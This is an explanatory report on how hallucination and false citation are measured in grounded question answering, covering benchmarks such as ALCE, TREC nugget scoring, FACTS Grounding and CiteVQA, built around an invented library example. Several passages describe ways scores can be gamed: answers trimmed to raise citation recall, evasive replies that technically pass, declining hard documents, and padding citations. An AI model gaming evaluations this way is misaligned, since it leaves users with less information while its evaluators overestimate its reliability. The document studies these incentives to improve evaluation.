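# Measuring hallucination and false citation in grounded question answering

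## What can go wrong in an answer that cites its sources

Grounded question answering means answering a question from a given or retrieved set of documents, usually with citations that link each statement to its source. Examples include the AI summaries at the top of search results, legal research assistants, and "deep research" products that write long reports from the web. Citations let a reader check the answer without redoing the search, but only if the cited documents exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. Researchers have built various tests to measure how often both conditions are met.

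### How a question becomes a cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model is connected to a searchable store of text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training and has no record of where an answer came from. The paper listed this lack of provenance among the field's open problems.

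Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used 100-word passages, short enough for a person to check and for several to fit into the model's input. When a question arrives, a search component ranks the passages against it, and may do so by shared keywords or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The system then gives the model the question, an instruction to cite, and the few highest-ranked passages, each with a label. Those passages are the context. The model writes its answer and adds, after each sentence, the labels of the passages that are supposed to support it. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the output is a series of statements s₁, …, sₙ, and each statement sᵢ has a list of cited passages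 Cᵢ.

Any of these steps can fail. Search may miss the answer. In the 2023 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the five best passages covered only 56.8% of the answers in one of their question sets. Even when search finds a relevant passage, that does not establish that the generated claim follows from it, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out.

Systems also differ in when they attach citation markers. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three designs. In generative citation, the model writes the statement and its marker in one step. An attribution-first system selects the evidence and then writes from it. A post-hoc system writes the answer and then looks for a passage that fits. A marker can therefore point to a passage that supports the statement but played no part in producing it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines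 this gap under the term "citation faithfulness".

Deep research products add more steps between the source and the answer. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which one model condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed text, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report, a process they compare to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets copied from a single page went wrong in 3.8% of the sampled cases, while summaries that merged everything a search had returned went wrong in 62%. These figures come from a judge model, a language model that labels answers in place of a person. It matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between them is very large.

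### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term spread from there. Summarisation researchers adopted it with little change. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any stretch of text that the input document does not support, whether or not it is true. Later work on models that answer without a document used the word for fluent statements that are false about the world.

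The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose context gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

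A statement in an answer can be true even if the source does not support it. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election. One model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a journalist's summary. A statement can also match its source and be false. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a post on his own little-visited website about tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The post put him first in a South Dakota championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the win, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The same report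 describes a Google summary that was both false and unsupported by its source. It stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame, but linked to the hall's list, which includes him.

| Statement | Context | Supported by the context? | True about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith is standing for mayor of London | News article on his selection | Yes | Yes |
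| The election is in 2016 | The same article, which gives no year | No | Yes |
| Germain won a hot-dog championship | Germain's invented blog post | Yes | No |
| There is no record of Ma's induction | List of inductees that includes Ma | No | No |

How often unsupported claims are also false seems to depend on the model. In the 2020 study, more than 90% of the details that summarisers added from outside the document were wrong, so "unsupported" was a fair proxy for "false". Models with more pretraining had a larger share of additions that were true. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, analysed 1,609 of Google's AI summaries. In 630 of them, the answer was correct and the cited pages supported every claim. In another 842, the answer was correct but at least one claim lacked support. Some of the unsupported claims in these 842 summaries may be false, because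 Webb checked support for every claim but correctness only for the fact that the question asked for. Oumi also sells the kind of detector that it used to judge support.

Even researchers who define hallucination carefully count different things. Liu and colleagues ask anyone who reports a hallucination rate to specify the reference for what is true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Under their definition, an answer counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false, and a claim that nobody can settle is "unknown". In their example, the retrieved document describes Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, as fictional and without a capital, but the model's answer gives it a capital called Freedstadt and two million inhabitants. The claim about the capital is false, while the claim about the population is unknown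 and so isn't counted as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would count it, because nothing in the document supports it.

Commercial usage is looser still. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations for its research assistant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Hallucination-Free?* that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real legal documents. They count a response as hallucinated if it contains a factual error or cites a source that does not support its claim, which covers both main senses of the word. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" on its own to mean a statement that the context does not support, and "falsehood" to mean a statement that is wrong about the world.

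### One question, five passages and six failures

Suppose a resident of Eskerby, an invented town, asks when the Alder Street library reopened after the flood, who paid for the repairs and how much they cost. Search returns five passages:

- **A**, council notice, 3 March 2021: "The Alder Street library is closed after last night's flood. Water reached the ground-floor shelves."
- **B**, local newspaper, 12 September 2022: "The Alder Street library reopened on Saturday. The children's room stays shut until spring."
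- **C**, council minutes, June 2021: "Library repairs approved. The county will pay half and the council's insurer the rest."
- **D**, library web page: "Open Monday to Saturday, 9 to 5. We lend books, films and garden tools."
- **E**, local newspaper, May 2023: "The town's new flood wall cost £2.1 million."

The system produces this answer:

> The Alder Street library reopened in September 2021 (B). The flood had reached the ground-floor shelves. The county and the council's insurer each paid half of the repair bill (D). The repairs cost £1.4 million, according to the council's *Flood Recovery Review* (F).

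The opening sentence contradicts its source, since passage B is from September 2022. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, one that distorts material in the document, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which adds material from outside it. Passage B is about the reopening, so a reader who glances at it without noticing the date will think it supports the sentence.

The sentence about the shelves has no citation. Passage A supports it, but the reader would have to search the passages to find that out. Magesh and colleagues call such a response ungrounded and classify it as "incomplete", since it asserts nothing false about any source. Hirsch and colleagues count it as a mistake, labeled "uncited output".

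The sentence about who paid has an unsupported citation, because passage D contains opening hours. Buchmann and Gurevych would call this a citation failure, because the passages do contain evidence for the statement but the system cited the wrong one. They distinguish it from response failure, where no combination of the documents supports the statement, so no citation could be right. A better citation method could therefore fix the sentence about who paid, but not the wrong date.

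The last sentence contains two failures. One is a fabricated reference, since neither passage F nor the *Flood Recovery Review* exists. *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, distinguishes this "citation hallucination" from "statement hallucination", in which the source is real but the text departs from it. Access to live search does not prevent fabrication. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten search-connected systems were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Software around the model can prevent some fabrication. Anthropic offers developers a feature that splits the supplied documents into sentences and ties each citation to them. Its documentation, *Citations*, describes the results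 as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong passage, as it would if the answer cited passage D for the repair bill.

That sentence also fails by giving a repair cost when none of the passages contains one. The system should have abstained by saying that the documents do not contain the figure. Deleting the reference to F would leave the invented £1.4 million in place. A system could do equally badly with a real source by answering "£2.1 million" and citing passage E, which is about a wall. Magesh and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked LexisNexis's assistant for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The assistant offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search component matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff,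 William Luther.

The answer also omits the fact that the children's room stayed shut until spring, so a parent who took a child there in October 2022 would have had a wasted trip. Checking the four sentences against their citations can't reveal this omission. Someone has to decide beforehand which facts a good answer should contain (researchers call each one a nugget) and then look for them.

### What counts as support

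If the system corrects the marker on the repair bill from D to C, two raters could still reasonably disagree about whether passage C supports the sentence. The minutes record that the county *will* pay half, but the answer states that it *paid*. Without an agreed rule, the raters' counts would not be comparable.

Most of this research follows a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if a generic hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Raters first judge whether they can interpret s, and then whether P supports it. In a conversation about George Harrison, for example, "he was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall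 Music* was released". A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement, since his age follows from the two dates. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) built a task on this standard. A system receives a question and returns an answer with a pointer to one passage in a fixed collection. The system's score is the share of questions on which a majority of raters find the answer attributable to the passage. Raters do not have to search for evidence, and systems are not penalised for good answers missing from a fixed answer key. Gao and colleagues extended the idea to longer answers with several citations per sentence, and replaced the rater with a classifier that checks whether the cited passages, joined together, entail the statement.

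Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to other measures. The claim that Germain won a hot-dog title therefore passes the AIS test, because his blog post supports it. A high AIS score is evidence about how a system handles its sources, but someone still has to check whether those sources are reliable.

The test also returns only yes or no, which Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, consider too blunt. From "The cat sat on the mat", a system can quote what the cat sat on, or it can infer that an animal sat there, which requires the premise that a cat is an animal. The test counts both answers as supported, yet an inference deserves closer checking than a quotation. When Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems for the revenue of a fictional company, one repeated the figure, one rounded it, and one treated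 "revenue" as the document's "total revenue" without saying so. They propose labelling the kind of support but have not yet tested a set of labels, and they concede that raters would find it hard to apply too fine a scheme consistently.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study these failures in seven ways. Benchmarks with fixed documents count the statements that the cited passages support and the nuggets that an answer leaves out. Altered-document tests remove the answer from the documents or add a contradiction, then record whether the system abstains or reports the conflict. Judge validation compares judge models' labels with human labels, and many of the other counts depend on it. Source lookups check whether a cited work exists. Audits test live products by asking them questions. In intervention experiments, researchers change or delete a passage to see whether the answer changes.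 Reader experiments measure how citations affect people's trust.

For every method, the question is how much its figures indicate about whether a user can rely on the system. In the Eskerby answer, a source lookup would flag one of the three citations but miss that the reopening date is wrong.

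## Benchmarks that supply the documents

Anyone with the newspaper report can see that the Eskerby answer gives the wrong reopening date. Benchmarks with fixed documents let testers check thousands of answers in the same way. The researchers decide in advance which texts a system may use, so every system works from the same evidence and others can repeat the test. Some benchmarks give the model one document with each question. In others, each system searches a frozen collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a single day.

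### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual definitions of these two measures come from ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. It contains 1,000 questions from each of three sets: ambiguous factual questions, questions whose answer is a list, and "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For the Reddit questions, a system searches 899 million web passages. For the others, it searches a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages.

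The scoring program treats each sentence as a statement sᵢ with its cited passages Cᵢ. The classifier that checks support, written φ(premise, hypothesis), outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. For citation recall, the premise is the joined text of all the cited passages, written concat(Cᵢ). The statement scores

- 1 if Cᵢ contains at least one passage and φ(concat(Cᵢ), sᵢ) = 1
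- 0 otherwise.

An answer's recall is the average score of its statements. A statement without a citation scores 0, even if it is true and a passage in the context supports it.

Citation precision is an average over citations instead of statements. The program first looks for irrelevant citations. A citation c attached to statement sᵢ is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- (a) φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, which means that the passage does not support the statement on its own
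- (b) φ(concat(Cᵢ without c), sᵢ) = 1, which means that the other cited passages support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

Suppose an answer states that the Alder Street library closed in March 2021 and reopened in September 2022, and cites both the council notice (A) and the newspaper report (B). Neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, so removing either leaves the sentence without full support. Condition (b) therefore fails, and both citations count. If a system instead cites two passages that each support the whole sentence, both count because condition (a) fails. Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise this redundancy. Writers often add sources to strengthen a claim, and readers may welcome extra sources for something like medical advice.

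The rule goes wrong when passages overlap. If the same sentence also cited a second copy of the council notice, neither copy would support the whole sentence alone, and removing either one would leave the sentence supported. The program would therefore mark both copies irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot recognise partial support, and that this makes precision lower than it would be with human raters. Judged against human labels, the automatic labels were right 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

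### Counting the facts that are missing

Unlike either of these measures, nugget scoring detects that the original Eskerby answer left out the closed children's room. The method dates from the 2003 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on shared tasks and assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judge the results. An assessor lists the nuggets, marks the essential ones as "vital", and then ticks off the nuggets each answer contains.

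Reading and ticking takes a lot of time. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both steps in TREC's 2024 RAG track. Teams used a collection of 113 million web passages to answer 301 questions from Bing's search logs, in at most 400 words each. To create the nuggets, GPT-4o reads the passages that an assessor or another model has judged at least related to the question. As it reads, it revises a list of up to 30 facts, each one to twelve words long. It then labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is only worth having, and the program keeps the 20 most important.

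To match the nuggets, GPT-4o reads a system's answer and labels each nugget as fully stated, partly stated or absent. The strict scores give no credit for a partial match:

- score over all nuggets = nuggets fully stated ÷ all nuggets
- score over vital nuggets = vital nuggets fully stated ÷ all vital nuggets.

One of the questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues print five of the nuggets, four of them vital. In a sample answer, GPT-4o found two of the vital ones: that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that the trade could not have reached its scale without them. The answer only partly stated the vital nugget that they exchanged slaves for firearms and the "okay" nugget about a rise in slavery within Africa. It left out the remaining vital nugget, that the rulers waged wars to capture more slaves. On these five nuggets,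 the answer would score 2/4 for the vital ones and 2/5 overall.

Pradeep and colleagues checked the automatic scores against NIST's assessors on 45 sets of answers and 56 questions. They report agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the vital score, the fully automatic ranking of systems had a τ of 0.887 against a ranking based on nuggets that people had corrected and matched by hand. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Against nuggets that people had written from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Agreement was much weaker on single questions, with an average τ between 0.36 and 0.54, or roughly 68% to 77% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The automatic score is therefore good enough to rank systems over many questions, but too noisy to establish why a single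 answer was bad.

Much of the noise comes from deciding which nuggets belong on the list. When people corrected the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them, the average τ on single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Correcting a draft list took an assessor about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write one from scratch, and the same list can then be used for every system's answer. GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors at matching. It found full matches for 27.2% of nuggets, compared with their 35.6%, so its scores are not comparable with a person's even if the two rank systems alike.

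### One answer, four scores

Nugget scores in the TREC study cover only what the answer states. An answer gets full credit for a nugget with no citation at all. Combining the two kinds of scoring gives supported coverage, the share of nuggets that an answer both states and backs with a valid citation. Suppose the Eskerby system tries again:

> The Alder Street library reopened in September 2022 (B). The county and the council's insurer were to share the repair bill (C, D). The repairs cost £2.1 million (E). The children's room stayed shut until spring.

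Suppose also that an assessor has listed five nuggets: the flood closed the library in March 2021, the water reached the ground-floor shelves, the library reopened in September 2022, the children's room stayed shut until spring, and the county and the insurer would share the bill.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision | States a nugget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening | B | 1 | B: 1 | Yes |
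| Repair bill | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 | Yes |
| Repair cost | E | 0 | E: 0 | No |
| Children's room | None | 0 | No citation to score | Yes |

Passage D, the library's opening hours, is irrelevant because it supports nothing in the sentence and the council minutes (C) are enough without it. Passage E is about the flood wall and doesn't support the sentence on the repair cost, so neither that sentence nor its citation counts. Two of the four sentences have full support and two of the four citations count, so recall and precision are both 2/4. The answer states three of the five nuggets, so coverage is 3/5. One of those three is in the sentence about the children's room, which has no citation, so supported coverage is 2/5.

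A developer who wants a better recall score can now simply delete sentences:

| Version of the answer | Recall | Precision | Coverage | Supported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Without the repair cost and the children's room | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Reopening only | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The one-sentence answer has perfect citation scores but omits four of the five facts, so support scores alone reward a system for saying less. Supported coverage penalizes omissions, but it counts only nuggets, so the system could add ten invented sentences to its answer and still score 2/5. A fair report needs at least one measure of errors and one of omissions.

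Gao and colleagues tried this kind of shortcut on their own benchmark by presenting the top search result as the answer and citing it as its own source. The citation scores were almost perfect. A separate fluency check detected the shortcut because the passage was far longer than a human answer. When they kept only the first two sentences, the citation scores stayed near perfect, but the correctness score was low.

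A subtler way to raise the score is to generate several answers and keep the one that the classifier rates highest. Gao and colleagues did this with four ChatGPT answers to each of the ambiguous factual questions, selecting by automatic recall. In the sample that people also rated, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall as judged by people rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, about half as much. The rest of the automatic gain presumably came from choosing answers that the classifier had misjudged.

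In one of their experiments, the answers that were more correct were also less well supported by their citations. ChatGPT answered the Reddit questions from memory, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. These answers contained 18.6% of the expected claims, against 12.0% for answers written from five retrieved passages. But their citation recall was only 15.5%, against 51.1%, so a reader could have verified very little of them. The models are from 2023 and the scores are out of date, but the result still shows why a benchmark that reports only correctness or only support can favour the wrong system.

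### From the error rate per claim to the error rate per answer

Citation recall is a rate per statement, but a person who relies on an answer may care more about whether any of it is wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of lacking support, the probability that every claim in a 20-claim answer has support is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a 50-claim report, it is 36%. Saying that 98% of claims have support makes a system sound much better than saying that a third of its 20-claim answers contain an unsupported claim, though both descriptions are correct.

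The conversion assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely exactly true. If errors cluster, for example because the model sometimes misreads an entire document, the same 2% of bad claims affects fewer answers. In the extreme case, one answer in 50 is wrong throughout and the other 49 are error-free. A per-claim error rate therefore cannot replace a direct count of error-free answers.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts answers that contain no unsupported claims. People wrote 1,719 requests for this Google benchmark, each about a document from the web. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a maximum of 32,000. The requests include finding facts, summarising and rewriting, and each includes an instruction to use only the document. The writers avoided requests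 that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a failure usually means that the model didn't keep to a text it should have been able to follow.

Three judge models each label every response accurate or inaccurate. A single claim that needs support and lacks it makes the whole response inaccurate. The score is the share of responses labelled accurate, averaged over the judges.

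This rule also creates an incentive to say less, since each additional claim is another chance to fail. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges" which affected its revenue. The document supports every word of that reply. To block such answers, the judges also decide whether a response addresses the request, and a response that all three consider evasive counts as inaccurate. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Because the verdict must be unanimous, the check removes only the worst cases. A response that covers half of what the user needed would usually pass, and only something like a nugget list would show what was missing.

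The benchmark has 860 public requests that researchers can study and 859 private ones that make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. The documents are on the open web, so they may have been in any model's training data. Jacovi and colleagues respond that the requests are new and that people often ask new questions about old documents.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark. It kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their instructions. The new judges matched human labels somewhat better than the old ones, though still far from perfectly. The best score was 83.6 in the first version and 74.2 in the second. Because the judges changed and no model appears in both tables, the lower score is not evidence that newer models are worse.

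The second version is part of a suite of four tests. One of the others, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions with short answers that are hard to find, and gives every model the same search tool. The judge only compares the model's answer with the correct one. Models rank very differently on the two tests, as these scores from December 2025 show (ranks are out of the 15 models tested).

| Model | Grounding | Rank | Search | Rank |
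|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 1 | 63.9 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 2 | 60.0 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 3 | 77.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 4 | 83.8 | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 5 | 73.2 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 10 | 75.3 | 3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 14 | 74.8 | 4 |

OpenAI's o3 was among the best models at finding an obscure fact and next to last at writing a response that stayed within a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on Grounding and 20 points lower on Search. The margins of error are around two points, so chance doesn't explain either reversal, though the order of the models in second to fourth place on Grounding could easily be different.

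The design of the tests may explain part of the Gemini result. Cheng and colleagues removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably put that model at a disadvantage, and perhaps the larger Gemini model too. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two judges on Grounding, and in the first version of the benchmark, judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The gap of nearly 39 points between o3's Search and Grounding scores is harder to explain by test design. o3's Search score would have badly misled someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, as would the suite's overall score, which averages all four tests and placed o3 fifth.

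### Right answers with the wrong evidence

FACTS Grounding has no citations to check. A response passes if the document supports it, no matter where. The location of that support matters to a user with a 40-page contract. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can both answer a question and point to the evidence for its answer.

CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. The model sees images of the pages. It must answer the question and give the page number and box coordinates of each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. Models generated the questions, and Ma and colleagues discarded those that a model could answer without any document. They also hid one element at a time from a strong model, and labelled the element crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly.

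A judge model grades the answer from 0 to 5. It also grades, on the same scale, how well the content of the boxes supports the answer. A box counts as having found an element if the area they share is at least half of the area that the two cover together. An answer earns the joint score, called strict attributed accuracy, if

- its grade for correctness is at least 4, and
- either the grade for its evidence is at least 4 or the boxes find at least 60% of the crucial elements.

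The alternative in the second condition protects a model that cites good evidence which the answer key does not list.

| Model | Answer score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models in the table have nearly equal answer scores but very different joint scores, which also count the evidence. The answer score is the average grade multiplied by 20, while the joint score is a percentage of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of right answers with wrong evidence. The average grade does give a minimum for that share. Qwen3.6-Plus has an average grade of about 4.3. If grades are whole numbers, at least 64% of its answers must have received a 4 or a 5 to reach that average. Only 17.5% earned the joint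 score, so the model answered correctly but cited the wrong evidence on at least 47% of all questions.

Ma and colleagues call this "attribution hallucination", which in this report's terms is an unsupported citation. They found that imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures. Boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element accounted for 35% to 52%, depending on the model, and wrong answers made up the rest.

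That breakdown does not show whether the models failed to recognise the evidence or failed to give its coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this on 719 of the CiteVQA questions. They had six open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) answer each question twice, once giving coordinates for the evidence and once quoting it. A separate program then found the paragraph or table that best matched each quote.

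The models located at most 8% of the crucial elements when they gave coordinates and 26% to 47% when they gave quotes. With quotes, the share of correct answers that lacked proper evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, while the quality of the answers barely changed for five of the six models. The matching program alone does not explain the improvement, since searching with just the question found fewer of the right elements than searching with the model's quotes. Imprecise boxes alone do not explain it either, because the share located was still no more than 23.5% when Liu, Zhang and Xiao moved each box to the nearest paragraph, table or figure on its page.

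Much of what CiteVQA measured in these models was therefore an inability to write coordinates. One model often answered the question and then described where the evidence was in words, with a page number or section title, which earned no credit. Even after the change of format, at least 39% of each model's correct answers lacked the right evidence. A matching program can also mislead users, because it finds a best match for every quote and may highlight a plausible paragraph for one the model invented.

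Liu, Zhang and Xiao also trained the smallest of these models to quote better evidence, and the share of crucial elements it located rose from 39.9% to 51.3%. The trained model cited 4.6 elements per answer, up from 2.1, and citation precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When they cut its citations back to the earlier number, the gain disappeared. A judge model found the additional citations mostly relevant, so the training had some value. But the result shows the opposite incentive from the one in the Eskerby example, because a system can raise this kind of recall by citing more, which leaves the reader with more to check.

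It is easy to test whether a quote is genuine when the document is at hand. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) describes a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 scientific papers, which the software company Khoj built around its own tool for asking questions about papers. A text search checks whether each quoted passage appears in the paper, after correcting for the broken words and stray hyphens left by PDF text extraction. The benchmark also measures the share of required sections from which the model cites an acceptable passage. The answer key lists several acceptable passages for each section, since a paper often states the same finding more than once.

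In a trial of eight models on 100 of the questions, between 70.0% and 84.5% of each model's quotes occurred in the paper, and the share of required sections cited ranged from 63.6% to 95.5%. A judge model's grades for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged only from 4.7 to 5.0, so a test without the citation measures would have shown almost no difference between the models. Imran and Solanky describe a quote that fails the search as fabricated, but some may be close paraphrases or may fail because the text was extracted badly. The sample is also small, and the judge and the model that wrote the questions both come from Google's Gemini family. The model that wrote the questions received the top score for factual accuracy, 5.0.

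### Harder documents, higher rates

A score on any of these tests depends heavily on the documents used. The *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a public ranking that the company Vectara has run since 2023, illustrates this well. It tests summarisation instead of question answering, giving a model an article and instructing it to summarise using only the text. As of August 2025, Vectara labelled the summaries with its own detector, HHEM-2.1, and the leading models had such low and similar hallucination rates that the ranking no longer separated them.

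In late 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's 1,000 articles with a set of more than 7,700, as it explained in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Some of the new articles are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic chip. Hallucination rates were much higher than before. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

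Hallucination rates rose because the test had become harder, not because the models had become less reliable. Longer or more complex articles produced higher rates. The instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary with more claims that could be wrong, which may explain some of the increase. Vectara changed the instructions as well as the articles, so the new articles may not account for the entire increase.

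The rate covers only the articles a model summarises. A model could improve its rate by declining the difficult ones, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and it kept models below 95% out of its list of the top 25. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells both the detector used for scoring and a tool for correcting hallucinations. The announcement ends with an offer of both.

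Researchers working with Vectara have pointed out weaknesses in existing detectors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduce FaithJudge, which gives a judge model human-labelled examples of hallucinations before the model evaluates a new response. FaithJudge covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o.

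Several of these models were also tested on FACTS Grounding, where 25.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 54.4% of GPT-4.1's failed. Both rates are around four times those on FaithJudge, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-4.1 on both tests. The tests use different documents, requests and judges, and FACTS also counts evasive responses as failures. A statement such as "GPT-4.1 hallucinates 12% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test. Even a comparison between two models may not hold for kinds of documents they weren't tested on.

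### What a fixed set of documents cannot test

Fixed documents let evaluators separate errors in answering from errors in search. In one of TREC's 2024 tasks, the organisers gave every team the same 100 passages per question, so a worse search could not explain why one system omitted a fact that another included. Fixed documents also let a developer repeat a test after each change to a system, but the results are comparable only if the scoring stays the same, and it changed between the two versions of FACTS Grounding.

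Supplying the right document also removes much of the difficulty. Some CiteVQA questions come with several documents, only one of which contains the answer. When Ma and colleagues gave four models only that document, the models' answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points. A system that searches the web has to sort through far more documents, so good results on a supplied document are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what its users will get.

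Like the AIS test, these scores do not depend on whether the document is accurate. ALCE's copy of Wikipedia is from 2018, so a system can earn full marks for naming an office-holder who has since left. Jacovi and colleagues say explicitly that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even if that knowledge conflicts with the document. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model follows its source, and it is right for a user who wants to know what a contract contains. But under the same rule, a model given Germain's blog post as its document would fail if it pointed out that the hot-dog championship never took place.

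## Questions whose answer is not in the documents

On the benchmarks described so far, a system loses little by answering every question, because the documents nearly always contain what it needs. In ordinary use, the retrieved passages may not contain the answer, which is called null retrieval. The system should then abstain, either by declining to answer or by telling the user that the answer is not in the documents, but the Eskerby system invented a repair cost.

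Researchers test abstention with questions that the documents cannot answer. Several methods produce such questions, and they differ in how easily a system can notice that the answer is missing and in how certain researchers can be that the documents really lack it.

### Ways to withhold the answer

| Method | Eskerby version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | The model gets the question about the repair cost and no passages | Whether it declines when it has nothing to read |
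| On-topic passages without the answer | The model gets the minutes on who will pay (C) and the article on the flood wall (E) | Whether it notices that related text does not answer the question |
| Deletion from the index | The tester removes the minutes from the collection, and the system searches for who paid | Search and answering together |
| False premise | "Why did the Alder Street library never reopen?" | Whether the model corrects the assumption |
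| Failed search | The search tool returns an error message | Whether the system reports the failure or writes as if the search had worked |

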